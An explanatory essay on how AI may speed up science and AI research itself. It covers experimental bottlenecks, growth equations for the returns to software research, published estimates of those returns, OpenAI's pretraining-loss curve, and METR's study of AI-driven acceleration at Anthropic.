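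Checking AI's work also uses some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking. The check may itself be an experiment, as when a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in living cells.

We would expect this from the model of complementary tasks, though we can't tell from the survey how low the cap is. The scientists estimated their own time savings and came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. A longer list can even be useful, since a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year does better choosing them from 500 than from 20.

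AI also still does a fairly narrow part of the work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million science-related messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found little robust evidence of how AI affects science as a whole.

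### Learning more from each experiment

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best AI used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts. If an AI could do that throughout a field, the effect would be the same as having 2.3 times as much equipment.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research agent, picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to show how much better the AI is at choosing, and the company that makes it selected the example. A drug that works on cells can still fail in patients.

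AI may also learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers who can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of full size can do a thousand times as many. If AI kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would keep rising without any new chips.

Simulation can replace some experiments. This already works well in fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer, although the tests need computing power and good data. Simulation is harder in biology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes new "virtual cell" models that aim to predict, without laboratory work, how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. Researchers still have to test real cells to find out when such a model is wrong, and the data needed to train simulations of more complicated experiments are scarce. Google DeepMind likewise treats the best materials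 its AlphaEvolve system finds as leads, because someone still has to make and measure them.

### Running more experiments at once

When each experiment is slow, researchers can run many side by side. In March 2020 British doctors began the RECOVERY trial, which tested several Covid-19 treatments at the same time in more than 170 hospitals. About three months later they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. They found enough patients quickly because they recruited in so many places. They still had to wait 28 days for each patient's result, because their main measure was survival at 28 days.

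Robots can also add capacity, because a laboratory that runs day and night has 4.2 times the working hours of one that runs 40 hours a week, even with the same instruments. But the Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that robots can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories are also expensive. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of them, which is little compared with what AI companies spend on computing.

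Experimental methods also improve. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later, so a test that was once too expensive became routine. Aghion and colleagues include in their model the possibility that a very capable AI might find ways to speed up progress in physical tasks, in which case today's bottlenecks would be a poor guide to later ones. They add that natural laws may stop some of those tasks from improving much.

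### Delays with a hard minimum

A delay can last for years and still have no fixed minimum length. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The American drug regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could change that rule quickly, unlike the speed at which cells divide.

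Some questions are about what happens after many years, so answering them requires waiting. In the British ProtecT trial, doctors assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring, and followed them for about 15 years. Only 45 of the men died of the disease. With ten times as many men, the doctors would have seen 45 deaths much sooner, but they would have learned only about the early years and still would have had to wait to find out who was alive in year 15.

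Researchers usually get round this by finding an early sign, such as a blood test result, that predicts the later outcome. To confirm that the sign works, someone has to wait the full 15 years at least once. Old medical records already cover some of that waiting, so an AI with access to them might find reliable signs quickly. But a treatment that works in a completely new way may break the link between the sign and the outcome, and then the only safe test is to wait for the outcome again.

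| Cause of delay | What could shorten it | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data and writing up results | More or faster AI | Very short |
| Queues for laboratory space | More laboratories, longer hours | None, once someone has built enough |
| Notice periods and approvals | Different rules | None set by nature |
| Finding patients | More hospitals | Depends on how many people have the disease |
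| Growing cells and completing reactions | Faster cells, better catalysts, simulation | The time the process takes |
| Watching for long-term effects | Early signs, old records | The full period, for effects that nothing earlier predicts |

A hard minimum matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If every experiment takes two years, a field can run only five in a row in a decade, whether it has a thousand researchers or ten billion. More researchers could still test more candidates in each round. With the Pareto search distribution from earlier, testing a thousand times as many candidates would make the best one about ten times better.

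## Including AI that improves AI research

So far, the size of the research workforce has been an outside input to the growth equation. Developers added researchers by building more computers or cutting running costs, and the equation described how much progress followed. If AIs do the research and the research is about AI, part of that progress increases the workforce.

Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, measured as the amount of research work an AI does with a unit of computing power. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If people do none of the work, research effort S equals C times A. Ord puts this into the growth equation, which in the notation used so far becomes:

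$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{-\beta} = \alpha\, C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With hardware fixed, C is constant, so only the last term can change the growth rate. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows toward zero. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases because β is positive in each.

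Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling requires 1.74 times as much research as the one before, but it also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 0.87 times as long. By the eleventh doubling, the research required has grown 256-fold and the workforce 1,024-fold, so it takes three months.

| β, with λ at 1 | Research for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
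|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 20 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 8 times | About 350,000 years | About a million years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and takes such a result to mean that the model must stop applying before then. In the third row, growth slows, but ten doublings in 20 years still give a thousandfold improvement with no new hardware. As in the original equation, no row has a ceiling.

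Crowding (λ) matters as much as difficulty (β). If λ were 0.75 instead of 1, a β of 0.8 would make growth fade. Researchers therefore usually report the ratio of λ to β, which they call r or the *returns to software research*. When r is above 1, the equation produces a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in hardware or the number of human researchers.

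### Why the economy's exponent doesn't settle it

There is no reason for AI software to have the same β as the whole American economy, where it is about 3. If it did, r would be about a third and the last row of the table would apply. Estimates of β by Bloom and colleagues range from 0.2 for chips to more than 7 for corn, and the economy-wide figure is based on total factor productivity, which covers haircuts and house building as well as software.

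The unit of measurement matters too. When the question was only how fast a technology improves, any scale could be used, though the choice changed β. In the feedback loop, S equals C times A, so A has to be measured on a scale where doubling it doubles the AI workforce. If every tenfold gain in efficiency counted as one extra point, doubling the score would not double the workforce, and comparing the resulting β with λ would be meaningless. For the same reason, an exponent for TFP can't be used here.

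The ratio is easier to measure than either exponent. During steady growth, β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, so:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 2, or 1.58. (These rates are too large to approximate r by dividing one percentage growth rate by the other.) The method requires a period in which human research effort grew steadily, and it assumes that AI researchers would face the same returns.

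### What the estimates say about software

The Tadepalli study of efficiency and capability collects most of the published estimates of r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) made an early estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, which would make growth fade. Eth and Davidson (2025) divided the pace of efficiency gains in several fields by the growth of research inputs and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used computer vision, in which programs identify what is in an image. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made one estimate for vision and another for language models.

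| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All of these estimates are far above the economy's one third. Most are slightly above 1, but only the language-model range lies entirely above 1. Several of the studies use similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

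A loop can also run through more than one technology. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) treat AI as one sector in a feedback loop that covers the whole economy, with discoveries in each sector helping research in others. A simple two-sector case shows why this matters. Suppose AI researchers improve both software and chips, and the workforce grows with the product of the two. In steady growth each technology grows at its own r times the growth rate of the workforce, and the workforce grows at the sum of the two rates. Acceleration then requires only that:

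$$r_{\text{software}} + r_{\text{chips}} > 1$$

If returns were 0.8 in software and 0.3 in chips, progress would fade if AI improved only one of them but accelerate if it improved both. An r below 1 for software therefore rules out an explosion with fixed hardware, but one could still happen if AI also improved chips. This wider feedback loop is slower because a new chip design can't be used until someone builds a factory to make it.

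### Two conditions instead of one

The calculation so far assumes that AI already does all the research. In Tadepalli's model of complementary tasks, people still do some of it, and AI's share grows as the technology improves. A software intelligence explosion in this model requires two kinds of progress at once.

Efficiency still has to grow fast enough. The range of tasks AI can do must also expand fast enough to keep raising the cap set by tasks that still require humans. This expansion would not be enough alone, because the same number of AI workers, running on a fixed amount of computing power, would have to cover more tasks.

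Each condition becomes a ratio that has to exceed 1:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{g_{\text{efficiency}}}{g_{\text{effort}}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{g_{\text{human share}}}{(1-\sigma)\,g_{\text{effort}}}$$

Each g is a yearly rate of change in logarithms, and the g for the human share measures how fast people's part of the work is shrinking. The factor 1 − σ comes from the cap derived earlier, which rises by 1/(1 − σ) per cent when the human share shrinks by 1%. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, that rise is about 2.6%.

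Tadepalli estimates an efficiency ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. At that ratio, doubling the research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to double the research again.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so estimating the capability ratio takes more steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed. He then estimates how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling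 of the length automates about 60% of the work people still do. On these figures, software progress alone would shrink the human share by 69% a year, while the condition requires only 28.5%. The ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli fitted the 60% figure to only 15 tasks, those in METR's set that take people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour gives a much slower rate of automation and lowers the capability ratio to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0) has almost the same effect. Either change alone leaves the ratio above 1, but together they lower it to about 0.5.

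To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs for each from ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

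### How fast is efficiency growing?

Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations, more than learning everything else. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of that rate. The next table shows what each estimate would imply by itself, assuming the same growth in staff.

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
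| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can run. It comes from *The Price of Progress*, which measured the cost of completing a whole test rather than the price per token, since newer models often write far more tokens to reach an answer. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the paper found a 3.2-fold gain a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The data cover only open models over about a year and a half.

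The last estimate is so low because many improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example. A design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network handles each token, might cut the cost of a small training run by 10% and the cost of one 100,000 times larger by a factor of four. If a company finds the design and then scales up its computing, it will credit the fourfold gain to research, although most of that gain would not have occurred with fixed hardware.

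Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before their computing has grown much. In his illustration, matching a 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 3.3 times as much computing, while using the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale would give a 2.5-fold gain. This is a good argument against the lowest row of the table, which discards gains that a company already training at large scale would keep. But even with Davidson's invented numbers, r falls by about a quarter, and a fall of 7% would be enough to bring Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 below 1.

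Some past gains may also be hard to repeat. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the gain from data came from better filtering, which an AI could presumably continue to improve, but some came from collecting more of the web, which contains a limited amount of text. The models were very small, and AI companies' private data may have improved differently.

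The denominator is at least as uncertain as the numerator. If computing for experiments counts as a research input alongside staff, effort has grown 3.2-fold a year and the efficiency ratio drops to 0.80. If the relevant workforce is everyone in AI research and engineering, which grows by only 23% a year, the ratio is about 4.4. The formula also assumes that growth has settled. Staff growth at the leading companies jumped after ChatGPT came out, and efficiency may not have caught up yet, in which case the formula understates r. Unrecorded help from AI tools would make the formula overstate r, because research effort would have grown faster than staff.

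Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also makes an explosion look harder, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person could as only a gain in efficiency. Ord points out that all models of this kind describe a growing supply of AI labour, but developers could also spend the effort on making each AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better.

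### The time one round takes

In the equation, an improvement helps the researchers as soon as they find it, but in practice someone has to build it into a new system first. Ord calls the time it takes to find an improvement and build it in the *generation time*, and shows that it limits the pace of progress however large the returns are.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, because people still have to make the chips, the first four doublings still take 45 months, but every later one takes three months. After four years the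 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year, instead of becoming infinite.

If each round brought a bigger percentage gain than the last, growth could keep accelerating even with a fixed time per round. It still could not reach infinity in a finite time, because that time would contain only finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount. Ord concludes that this kind of growth, faster than exponential but always finite, is normal in a realistic loop, although it hardly ever occurs in the simpler equation.

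Ord suggests generation times of seconds for redesigning the software wrapped around a model, months for improving pretraining, and decades for replacing the machines that print chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of gains quickly unless the slower loops keep up.

He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could well go through several phases. At first, efficiency grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, each round gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is steady again but much faster. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches whichever limit it meets first. Forethought roughly estimates that software could still improve by a factor of 10¹², or about 40 doublings. At one doubling a month, the fast phase could last little more than three years.

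In the middle of that sequence, someone who measured only the rising growth rate might mistakenly forecast that it would rise forever, and someone who saw only the steady phase might mistakenly conclude that AI had stopped helping.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which showed AI progress speeding up sharply on that measure. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

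*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. The tester shows the model the start of a text, records the probability it gave to the token that came next, and repeats this for every token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

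According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and a later model at about 0.76 (47%) began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50%).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss for 13 models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

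The bend may be partly an effect of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and progress in the slow years would look slower than it was. The test sample is also small, and Ord has publicly worried that the curve's shape is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, and a change of tokens in 2024 could not by itself explain a steep fall in 2026.

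Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason. The two models had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. The loss curve therefore doesn't show that AI stopped improving between 2023 and 2025, when the curve was flat, or that AI in general now improves seven times as fast because the curve is steep.

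### What the acceleration cost

Research productivity depends on effort as well as progress, so a faster fall in loss is not evidence that ideas have become easier to find. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, which is more than fivefold over the about two years between the midpoints of METR's two periods. If that pace continued into 2026, the growth in staff would match most of the sevenfold acceleration, and the improvement per employee would have changed little.

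Staff are only one input. Loss falls when a company uses more computing and when it finds better methods, and readers cannot tell from the published curve how much each contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that no model could get below a loss of 0.5 on this code, since nobody can predict every name a programmer will choose. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in useful computing, meaning chip-hours multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, removes a fifth of the loss above that floor. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about a hundredfold increase. OpenAI could have achieved this with a hundred times as many chip-hours and no new ideas, with the same chip-hours and methods a hundred times as efficient, or with a tenfold gain in each. If chip-hours stopped growing, only the gains from better methods would continue.

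The illustration also shows rising cost, because the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.082 and the second by only 0.066. A steady rate of improvement therefore needs computing or efficiency to grow faster and faster. The floor on loss also sets a ceiling on quality by this measure, though a model could keep improving at other things.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for the bend in METR's line that doesn't require feedback from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Delayed ideas and unused computing power would then have arrived together, at the point where the line bends. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November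 2026, or 0.06 a year. If the underlying progress was spread evenly, it was less than three times the earlier rate, rather than seven times. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but does not claim to have proved it.

The comment also gives a rough generation time for pretraining of five to six months, the gap between that model and the next major one. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which would allow only three or four successive runs a year, even if AI did all the thinking between them instantly.

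METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence about AI's contribution at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

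METR was confident that faster growth in *training* computing did not explain the speed-up, but this did not rule out growth in computing for *experiments*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy them more computing to test their ideas. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles the computing in response, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves AI responsible for about 44% of the speed-up.

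With fixed hardware, the same doubling of labour would speed up progress by only 46%, a much weaker feedback effect than the observed doubling suggests. The condition that λ must exceed β applies when hardware has stopped growing, but both companies' accelerations happened while hardware was growing fast.

Companies could test the condition more directly than outsiders can. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of the date. Davidson asks companies to train models with each year's new methods at the previous year's scale and publish the efficiency gain. Dividing that gain by the growth in research effort, including AI labour and experimental computing, would give an estimate of r that larger training runs could not inflate.
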